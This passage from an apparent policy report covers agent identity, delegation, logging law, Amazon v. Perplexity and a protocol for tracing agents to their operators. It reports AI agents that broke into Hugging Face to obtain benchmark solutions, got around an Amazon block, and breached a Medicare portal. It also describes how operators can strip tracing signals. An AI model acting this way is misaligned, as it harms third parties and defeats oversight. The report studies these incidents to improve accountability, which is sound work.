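4. Before each action, the customer database checks the token and the shop's current rules. It records the result in a log that the agent can't edit.

The afternoon's log would look like this:

| Time | Instance | Acting for | Task | Action on record 4471 | Permission check |
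|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | refund-0931 | The shop | Answer customer email | Read | Allowed |
| 14:02:13 | cleanup-0054 | Marta | Merge duplicates | Read | Allowed |
| 14:02:19 | refund-0931 | The shop | Answer customer email | Edit | Allowed |
| 14:02:26 | cleanup-0054 | Marta | Merge duplicates | Delete | Refused: refund in progress |

Jonas and the accounts agent were not involved. The clean-up agent read the record six seconds before the refund agent opened a refund on it, then tried to delete the record using out-of-date information. A check at the start of the task would have allowed the deletion, but the check at 14:02:26 prevented it. The shop can also suspend the clean-up agent without interrupting refunds.

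The short expiry limits the damage from theft, because someone who copies the token has at most 15 minutes to use it, compared with months for a typical shared key. The shop can reduce the risk further with DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to the instance's key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

The log entry "acting for Marta" shows whose authority the instance used, but it does not show who wanted the deletion. Her name would also appear if a planted instruction had caused the deletion. To find the cause, an investigator would need Marta's original request and the material the agent read before it acted.

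### Passing authority from agent to agent

A chain of agents is harder to record. Suppose Marta asks a coordinating agent to improve the customer database. The coordinating agent passes the duplicates to the clean-up agent, which starts a sub-agent to compare addresses. Each agent should receive less authority than the one before it. Marta can read, edit and delete records, the clean-up agent might be allowed to read and merge them, and the sub-agent should be allowed only to read addresses. If the sub-agent asks the clean-up agent to delete something, the clean-up agent shouldn't treat the request as proof of permission. Otherwise, it becomes a confused deputy.

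*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design with this property. Software checks each action before it happens, limits each agent to authority that everyone above it in the chain also holds, and keeps a branching record of who delegated what. In a simulated purchasing task repeated 50 times, the design allowed no violations of its strict rules. This result depended on checks that recognised every forbidden action. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations rose with the error rate. The experiment supports putting checks before actions, but does not show how well a company could write the rules.

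Existing standards only partly support such a chain. RFC 8693, an OAuth extension published in 2020, lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but only for information. A service must base its decision on the current agent and the person it acts for, so it can't refuse a request just because an earlier agent was untrustworthy. According to NIST, work on a newer specification called Transaction Tokens is exploring how to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain and narrow that authorisation at each step.

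Delegated authority can also last longer than intended. If each agent can issue a fresh 15-minute token just before its own expires, the coordinating agent's authority ends after 15 minutes, but the clean-up agent's could last until minute 30 and the sub-agent's until minute 45. The access system should therefore make every token expire no later than the one it came from. Stopping the coordinating agent may not stop the others, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown signal down the chain and giving sub-agents a time limit in case the signal never reaches them.

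A valid chain of tokens also doesn't guarantee that the agents have preserved the meaning of the task. Marta asked for a better database. The coordinating agent might turn this into "remove redundant records", and the clean-up agent might interpret "redundant" as "no orders in the past year". It could then delete the records of customers Marta wanted to keep, even though every token was genuine. Recording her exact words alongside the tokens would help an investigator, but software can't easily check whether an action matches them.

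Standards bodies haven't settled on a common solution. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares several competing proposals, two of which were developed independently under the same name, AAuth. One is an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, and the other would extend OAuth. A third, AIMS, is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Reid and colleagues' confidence in mature standards is therefore better justified for a single agent than for a long chain. NIST has also excluded outside agents from untrusted sources from the first stage of its project, although they are harder to trace after causing harm than the shop's own agents.

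### Whether the AI Act requires an identifier for each agent

Four provisions of the AI Act deal with records of high-risk systems, so they will cover the hotel chain's recruitment agent from December 2027 but not the shop's three agents. Article 12 comes closest to requiring identifiers. It requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, with a level of traceability appropriate to its purpose. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and deployer.

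Article 12 doesn't mention running instances. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition cameras in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and which people verified the result. They don't have to identify the running instance.

A log that doesn't identify instances could still fall short of Article 12's purpose. Suppose the recruitment agent runs as five instances, each ranking 80 of 400 applications, and a hidden instruction in one CV distorts one instance's ranking. If the log records only "recruitment agent", a recruiter has to recheck all 400 applications instead of the 80 that instance ranked. Instance identifiers would prevent this, but so would a session number or a list of the CVs behind each ranking. The Act therefore seems to require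 enough detail to find the problem, but not an identifier for each instance. Instance identifiers are probably the simplest way to provide that detail.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and deployer each to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A sub-agent may run on another supplier's servers. If neither the software firm nor the hotel chain controls that supplier's logs, these articles don't require either of them to keep that part of the record. The firm can close this gap by requiring the supplier to keep logs and share them.

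Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for recruitment, to register itself and the system in an EU database before sale, with some exceptions. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use, but a private hotel chain doesn't have to. One entry covers every copy the provider sells, so the database would help someone find the firm behind the product, but not the instance that rejected a particular candidate.

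### Traceability and privacy

A log that identifies every agent and the person behind it is also a detailed record of employees' work. It would show when Marta started each task, how long it took and how often she overrode the agent. Under EU data protection law, this is personal data, and replacing her name with a code doesn't change that as long as the shop can still look up whose code it is. The shop must have a legal basis for collecting the data, and must keep only what it needs for only as long as it needs it. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, generally has a say when the company introduces technology that can monitor their performance.

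Some of NIST's ideas would increase the conflict. Booth and colleagues want to track the prompts and data sources that influence an agent's actions, which would help an investigator find a planted instruction. But a prompt can include private details, for example if Marta asks an agent to reschedule her meetings around a hospital appointment. The log could also defeat a legitimate deletion request, for example if it kept a full copy of customer 4471's record after she asked the shop to erase her data.

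The shop can reduce the conflict by storing prompts separately from the main log. The main log needs only a code for the employee, a code for the record, the type of action and the result of the permission check. The shop can delete the prompts sooner and require two people to approve access to them during an investigation. It would lose some evidence if someone discovered a problem late, but most investigations of a deleted record start within days.

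Identifiers that outsiders can see also create a privacy risk. If a customer's shopping agent showed the same permanent identifier to every website, retailers could combine their records and track the customer across sites. Ramil and colleagues propose a framework that relies on a registry, typically a blockchain, from which identifiers are hard to remove even after someone links them to a person. A safer design, which OpenID Connect already offers for human users, gives the agent a different identifier for each website and lets only the issuer connect them. A retailer could still recognise a returning agent and block it if necessary, and an investigator with legal authority could ask the issuer who was behind it.

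## Amazon v. Perplexity and agents that use a customer's account

A company can give each of its own agents a separate login, but it can't do this for an agent that a customer uses. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon while logged in as the customer. Amazon says the agent posed as a person using Google Chrome. The dispute is about whether the agent needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. A federal appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but for a reason that leaves much of that question open.

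### How the dispute began

Perplexity's first shopping feature on Amazon, in November 2024, placed customers' orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) complained that this could make it hard for customers to return products. He wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

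Comet, a browser released in 2025, runs on the customer's computer and uses the customer's own account. When the customer asks the agent to find a product, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025 and objected. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked it on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past the block. Amazon alleges that Perplexity designed the update to do this. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

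Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon was using a "bully tactic" and cared more about showing people advertisements than about serving them, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries 'bully' over Amazon's legal threats* (2025). It also argued that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you", a line quoted in Constellation Research's *Perplexity, Amazon AI agent spat just the start*. Amazon said in a statement carried by Customer Experience Dive that outside applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and it launched its own shopping agents in 2025.

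### The rulings so far

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and requests a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues |
| 9 March 2026 | District Judge Maxine Chesney grants the injunction |
| Soon afterwards | The appeals court suspends it until it has heard Perplexity's appeal |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court cancels the injunction and sends the case back |
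| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court leaves its August ruling in place |
| 21 September 2026 | News outlets report Amazon's amended complaint |

The March order required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The suspensions probably kept the order from having much practical effect.

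Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the court's refusal in September. None of these decisions is a final judgment. Amazon had to show that it was likely to win to get a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court decided only that it wasn't likely to.

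### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and treated Amazon's refusal as decisive. A 2016 decision by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, supports her. It held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to the messages.

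The appeals court did not decide that question, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, set out both sides' arguments about access. Perplexity argued that access means entering a computer system, and that none of its computers had entered Amazon's. It said that Amazon's pages went first to the customer's browser, and that screenshots then went to Perplexity. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. It also argued that any intention behind a purchase was the customer's, because software has no intentions.

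Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while Comet's agent works through a purchase by itself. Perplexity's servers choose the steps, so Amazon views the agent's actions as Perplexity's. Amazon also pointed out that Perplexity had described the agent as behaving "like an efficient human shopper".

The court reasoned that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. It treated the agent as a tool that the customer had used to enter Amazon's systems. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Smith added that the law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading of the law could also have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

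Groups outside the case had similar worries. The Knight Institute warned in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools. The digital rights group EFF, whose technical explanation the court quoted at length, called the result legally and technically correct.

The concern about prosecuting customers is the most persuasive part of the ruling. The court's treatment of California law is less persuasive, because that law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. A company whose servers choose each click arguably causes access in this sense. The court dismissed the point in two paragraphs by repeating that the customer is the one who gains access.

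### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling depends on how Comet is built. Some other agents run a browser on their developer's servers, so the developer's computers contact the website. Their developers could not use Perplexity's best argument, and the Power Ventures decision might apply to them. Two agents could therefore make the same purchase for the same customer, with only one developer at risk under the hacking law. Smith also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control its agent closely enough to count as entering Amazon's systems.

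Amazon now disputes those facts. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Proving this could reopen the question of access.

The complaint also relies on contract law, which the appeals court had left available. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms require agents to identify themselves. But it was the customers who agreed to them, so Amazon's simplest remedy may be against customers it presumably doesn't want to lose. To recover money from Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity was also bound by the terms, or find another legal basis, such as a claim that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break them.

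In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's terms. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords, which it keeps in secure storage.

### What a website can observe

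When a customer logs in, the website sends the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. The site treats any request carrying that cookie as the customer's. An agent inside the customer's browser sends the same cookie from the same computer and internet address. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* concludes that, to the site, such an agent is "basically the user".

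The browser also sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text naming the browser and its version. Perplexity could have used it to announce that an agent was active, and its decision not to was central to the dispute. Amazon calls presenting Comet as Chrome a disguise. Educated Guesswork offers a more innocent explanation: new browsers commonly imitate popular ones because websites often give unfamiliar browsers worse service. Chrome's own string, for example, mentions Mozilla and Safari. That explains why Comet might have resembled Chrome at first, but it wouldn't excuse a change made to escape a block, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly made such a change.

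The site can still look for indirect signs, such as very fast clicks or no scrolling. Amazon identified both Comet and Muse without their help, but such detection makes mistakes. Suppose the online shop from earlier sections has 10,000 customer visits a month, 200 of them by agents. Its detector recognises 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It would flag 180 agents and 196 people, so blocking them all would turn away more people than agents.

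Admitting agents on special terms is no easier. The shop might want to let agents compare prices and buy a kettle, but not change a delivery address without the customer's confirmation. If it can't tell agents from people, it has to ask either everyone or no one for confirmation.

Identification would also help with hijacking. A seller could plant an instruction in a product photo or review, and a shopping agent might follow it and buy the wrong item. If the site knew which orders came from agents, it could check whether agents kept choosing one suspicious product. But identification wouldn't stop the agent from obeying the instruction. The appeals court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks in the declaration from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

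### How an agent can sign its requests

Any program can copy a user-agent string, so a site needs something harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a method that a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force took up in 2025, uses cryptographic signatures. If a customer's agent used it to visit the shop, it would work like this:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
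2. Before the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text containing the shop's web address, the current time, an expiry time and a reference to the key.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, along with the address where the shop can find the public key.
4. The shop fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired. It can keep the key for later visits.
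5. If the check succeeds, the shop applies whatever rule it has set for that developer's agents.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the developer's private key signed a request to this shop within the last few minutes. An impostor who copied a signed request could reuse it until it expired, unless it contained a random number that the shop accepts only once.

The signature identifies the developer's software, not the person behind it. The login cookie indicates whose account the agent is using, but a thief with a stolen password could direct a properly signed agent. Even if the customer is genuine, the signature doesn't show that she asked for this purchase or that nobody has hijacked the agent. The shop would need further evidence of what she authorised, such as a token from her that names the agent and sets a spending limit.

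Signing is harder for a browser like Comet than for an agent that runs on its developer's servers. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone could extract it and sign requests from any program. The developer would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy a separate key that it can cancel. The shop also can't learn much from an unsigned request, since people don't sign their requests either. Signatures let honest developers identify their agents, but tracing a harmful agent that never identifies itself takes other methods.

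### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could use to verify them. At least six used browser-like strings and IP addresses that made their traffic look human. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

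These figures count products at the end of 2025, not visits, so they don't measure the share of agent traffic that is identifiable. Some of the 30 products are business tools that rarely visit other companies' websites. Even so, seven is low for the best-known products, whose developers have reputations to protect.

Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, since identified agents are easier to block. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, yet TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's and Google's agents too. More developers would probably sign their agents' requests if large sites promised to admit well-behaved agents in return.

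### Whether the law requires an agent to identify itself

Neither EU law nor US federal law seems to contain a general duty for an agent to identify itself to a website. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but it applies only to systems intended to interact directly with people, such as the shop's refund agent. An agent that reads product pages and pays at the checkout deals only with the shop's server, so Article 50 doesn't require it to identify itself. If the same agent writes to an employee at the shop to ask about a late delivery, the duty arguably applies. The agent could meet that duty by telling the employee, without identifying itself to the shop's server.

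California law has a similar limit. Since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A 2016 US federal law comes closer to Amazon's complaint, because it bans getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. But it covers only event tickets and doesn't require a program to identify itself.

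For other purchases, the duty has to come from a contract. The online shop could copy Amazon and in its terms of sale require agents to identify themselves, but the customer who accepts those terms may not know what information her browser sends the shop.

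## The Hugging Face intrusion and tracing an agent to its operator

If an agent never identifies itself, its victim can record thousands of its actions and still not know who was running it. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing, and the two companies had been in touch about the intrusion before either realised this.

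### Two investigations of one intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but intended to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke into its systems to get them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Neither OpenAI nor an attacker had directed the intrusion, so it fits the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

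Hugging Face detected the intrusion through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, or even whether the model ran on a vendor's servers or was one anyone can download.

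| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents attack its systems | The test continues |
| 16 | Discloses the attack | |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Investigates an alert on its own research systems and starts stopping the test |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face login credentials and asks for their replacement |
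| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Nothing in the alert of 19 July pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found the credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the companies' first contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but agrees on how they discovered the connection.

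In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had found agents misbehaving on its own network, but it learned that they had attacked Hugging Face only by comparing evidence with that company.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made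 it already knowing what to look for.

Identifying the operator did not settle who was liable. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. But Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI says it never meant its agents to reach the internet. The law requires intentional access, so a case would probably be hard to prove.

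### The problem of split evidence

Hugging Face knew what the agents had done, but its records didn't show who held the account behind them. The agents had worked through a machine rented by a customer of another company, so their connections couldn't be traced directly to OpenAI. Even the server name was ambiguous, since the intruder might have been attacking OpenAI too.

A model vendor can link each session to an account and read the text that went into and out of the model. But it can't see all the effects of a command, or easily tell whether the command reached a practice target, a system whose owner had agreed to the test, or a stranger's computer. A vendor with millions of sessions has little reason to examine a particular one until a victim complains, and the victim doesn't know which vendor to complain to.

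OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, which should have made the connection unusually easy to find. If a customer had run the agents, that customer would have held part of the evidence and might have had a reason to hide it.

The split also affects basic facts, such as how many agents took part. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the rented machine and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but its timeline, which Schneier quotes, still refers to "the agent" in the singular. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face needed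 to find the one operator behind all 700 more urgently than it needed to count them.

### A protocol for tracing an agent

The stolen credentials connected the two investigations because the same rare strings appeared in both companies' evidence. A protocol that researchers proposed in 2026 would create such a match deliberately. It needs an authorised party, such as a police force or regulator, and the cooperation of the vendors that run the models. It works in four steps:

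1. After a victim reports an incident, the authority chooses one or more distinctive signals, keeps its choice secret, and places them in content that the agent will read.
2. The authority records when the agent read the content. It sends the signals to each participating vendor and asks for a search of a short period around that time.
3. Each vendor searches the text that its models received in sessions active during that period, and scores each session by how many of the signals it contains.
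4. The vendor reviews the sessions with high enough scores. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation.

Placing a signal is easy if the agent accepts messages. If it doesn't, the authority has to predict which page or file the agent will open next. A wrong prediction produces no evidence, but it doesn't lead to a false accusation either.

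Suppose an unknown agent contacts the online shop's support chat 400 times a day about the same parcel, because its developer forgot to tell it when to stop. The shop reports this to the authority, which randomly generates the case reference R7K2-M9XQ-4TVD. The shop includes this code in its reply to the agent at 14:02:10. The authority then asks vendors to search for the code in sessions active between 14:01:10 and 14:03:10.

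One vendor finds the code in two of its 50,000 active sessions. The first belongs to the shop, whose refund agent was handling the chat. The second belongs to a parcel-tracking company, and the vendor warns the company that its agent is stuck. A code of 12 random letters and digits has about 4.7 × 10^18 possible values, so a match by coincidence is practically impossible.

A match identifies an account, but the account holder may not be the culprit. If someone had hijacked the tracking company's agent, the search would still lead to the company. The session log might then contain the planted instruction, which would help investigators trace the attacker.

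### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the protocol on about 200,000 generated conversations, a similar number of archived web pages, and an agent attempting 15 hacking challenges in an isolated environment. When the operator did not filter what the agent read, the search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the challenges. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, up to the 13,000 in the largest trial, so it depends on how many sessions were active in the chosen period, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive.

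A fixed code can be lost by accident, for example when a voice agent mishears it or software leaves it out while condensing a long conversation. On web pages, the visible codes that survived best still reached the model more than 60% of the time after another language model had extracted the content. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also remove codes, because the agent rarely needs them for its work.

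The researchers therefore also tested signals based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The shop's reply might sound hurried, offer two remedies and blame a delivery delay. Each feature is common, but the combination is much rarer. If each of five features appears independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of those conversations will contain at least three of them.

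These signals are harder to remove because they are part of what the agent has to understand. A reworded complaint about a late delivery is still a complaint about a late delivery, and the agent can't answer properly without that information. The authority also keeps secret which signals it selected, so an operator who wants to be safe has to suppress many features that nobody planted.

The main results used five signals per session:

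| Setting | Matches required | Sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found when the operator knew the possible signals | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The weakest result was in conversations, where an operator who knew the full list of possible signals, but not which ones the authority had selected, escaped detection about four times in five. Using nine signals helped, but the authority has to work each additional signal into a natural conversation. Avoiding signals also made the agent less effective, cutting its success rate from 39% to 17% in separate runs of the hacking challenges with six signals. An operator who instead discarded every suspicious conversation would have lost 84% of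 the unmarked ones in one test. These losses might ruin a hacking operation, but a scammer who sends thousands of messages could perhaps accept them.

Even a 1.5% false-match rate would wrongly flag 750 of 50,000 active sessions. Using nine signals and requiring six to match cut the rate to 0.2%, or 100 sessions, but the search then found only 79% of marked conversations. The authority could repeat the process with new signals when the agent next wrote. If errors were independent, fewer than one innocent account would be expected to match both times. But they might not be independent, since a company whose customers all write in a similar style could match repeatedly.

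The tests didn't use a vendor's real traffic, and the hacking figure for false matches comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The results for fixed codes are convincing for operators who aren't hiding. The results for signals based on meaning justify a trial with a vendor, but a match on such a signal shouldn't be enough on its own to suspend an account.

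### What tracing depends on

The vendor must have kept the relevant text and be able to link it to an account. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations 11 days after the first recorded action, so a vendor that deleted its logs after a week would have lost some of the evidence. Some business customers also pay for services that don't store their prompts. The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems and generally don't require a model vendor to keep a searchable record of every customer's sessions.

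The vendor also has to search the right logs. A long string that the agents have already read can serve as a fixed code, so Hugging Face wouldn't have needed to plant one. Once it had cancelled the stolen credentials, it could have sent some of them to the main vendors and asked for a search. OpenAI's agents had been sharing such credentials with one another since 11 July, so a search on 17 July would probably have found them. That was three days before the companies made the connection and two days before agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. But OpenAI would have had to include its internal tests, because a search of customers' accounts alone would have found nothing.

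The protocol fails if the operator runs the model on its own computers, because no vendor has logs. A capable attacker could realistically do this. Hugging Face itself analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines after the safeguards of commercial models blocked its requests. An attacker who avoids vendors gives up some ability, but the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading ones.

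Finally, there must be rules on who may request a search. If anyone could, a stalker could send a code to a stranger's assistant and ask the vendor who the assistant belonged to. The researchers would limit requests to authorised parties, keep auditable records of them, and have the results reviewed by each vendor's abuse team or through a legal process. They leave open which bodies should qualify. A victim would also need a quick way to reach an authorised body, because an agent may stop before that body can place a signal.

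### The privacy cost of searching logs

The vendor runs the search internally, and the authority doesn't receive unrelated conversations. But software still examines the sessions of every customer active at the time, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the incident. This is similar to a police request for the details of every phone near a crime scene. In the shop's case, the search for a fixed code would reveal two accounts. A search by meaning with 750 false matches could lead the vendor's staff to read hundreds of private conversations, some about health or legal problems.

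A search is less intrusive when it covers a narrow time window. The shop's case needs a window of two minutes, while a search covering the whole attack on Hugging Face would span more than four days. The authority could limit that search to exact strings and to the times when an agent read them, according to Hugging Face's records.

The greater danger is that authorities might use the protocol for other purposes. A government could put a unique phrase in each copy of a confidential document, then ask vendors which accounts had summarised the leaked copy. The vendors' answers could expose a journalist, and the phrase in the leaked copy might expose the source. Limiting searches to cases of serious harm and requiring a judge's approval would reduce this risk. Approval takes time, so a vendor could preserve the relevant logs until the judge decides.

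### Tracing compared with registering agents in advance

The alternative is to register agents before they act, as in the A-corp proposal by Arbel and colleagues. They compare identifying the people behind agents to the know-your-customer rules for banks, which make financial transactions traceable to identifiable people. A victim who received an A-corp's certificate could use it to find the human owner without asking a vendor to run a search.

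| Deployment | Tracing after harm | Advance registration |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | A fixed code usually finds the account, but only after the harm has started | The victim can contact the owner at once, if the agent showed its certificate |
| Hijacked | Finds the hijacked agent's account, and the logs may contain the planted instruction | Identifies the owner, but not the attacker |
| Malicious | Can work if a vendor runs the model, less reliably if the operator adapts | Works only if others refuse unregistered agents and the registered identity is genuine |

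Registration is the better system for ordinary business. If the tracking company's agent had shown a certificate, the shop could have emailed the company after the tenth message and avoided the other 390. A certificate could also deter carelessness, since the owner would know that complaints would reach them.

Registering agents and issuing them certificates would have done little to help Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials and had no reason to present a certificate of their own. OpenAI might not have registered them anyway, because it didn't intend them to deal with anyone outside the company. Tracing is more useful here because it doesn't rely on the agent to identify itself.

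The two approaches also require different legal powers. A vendor can search its own logs for abuse if its contracts and data protection law allow it. To compel a search, an authority would generally need a court order or a specific statute, and possibly help from another country if the vendor is abroad. It would also need permission to place signals, which the shop can give for its own chat but not for anyone else's website. These powers can be limited to a single incident.

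Compulsory registration needs a law that covers every operator, including the great majority who never harm anyone. It also needs websites or computing providers to enforce it. Registration is a heavy burden on a person whose agent only books restaurant tables, and a public register would reveal who uses agents.

A narrower rule could require vendors to verify the identity of customers who run agents capable of serious harm, such as those with advanced hacking abilities. Tracing would then be more useful, because fewer searches would end at an account opened under a false name. The shop wouldn't have to register each copy of its refund agent, and the vendor would disclose the shop's name only to an investigator with grounds to ask for it. Attackers who run their own models would still avoid both the identity check and the search.

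## The Medicare portal breach and the duty to report

If an operator reports what its agent did, nobody has to trace the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't contact the responsible agency until 10 September. No law seems to have required it to act sooner.

### What the agent did and when OpenAI knew

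The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The government acknowledged in September that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

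OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept access. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

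| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
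| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of the breach |
| By 24 September | The government makes the breach public |

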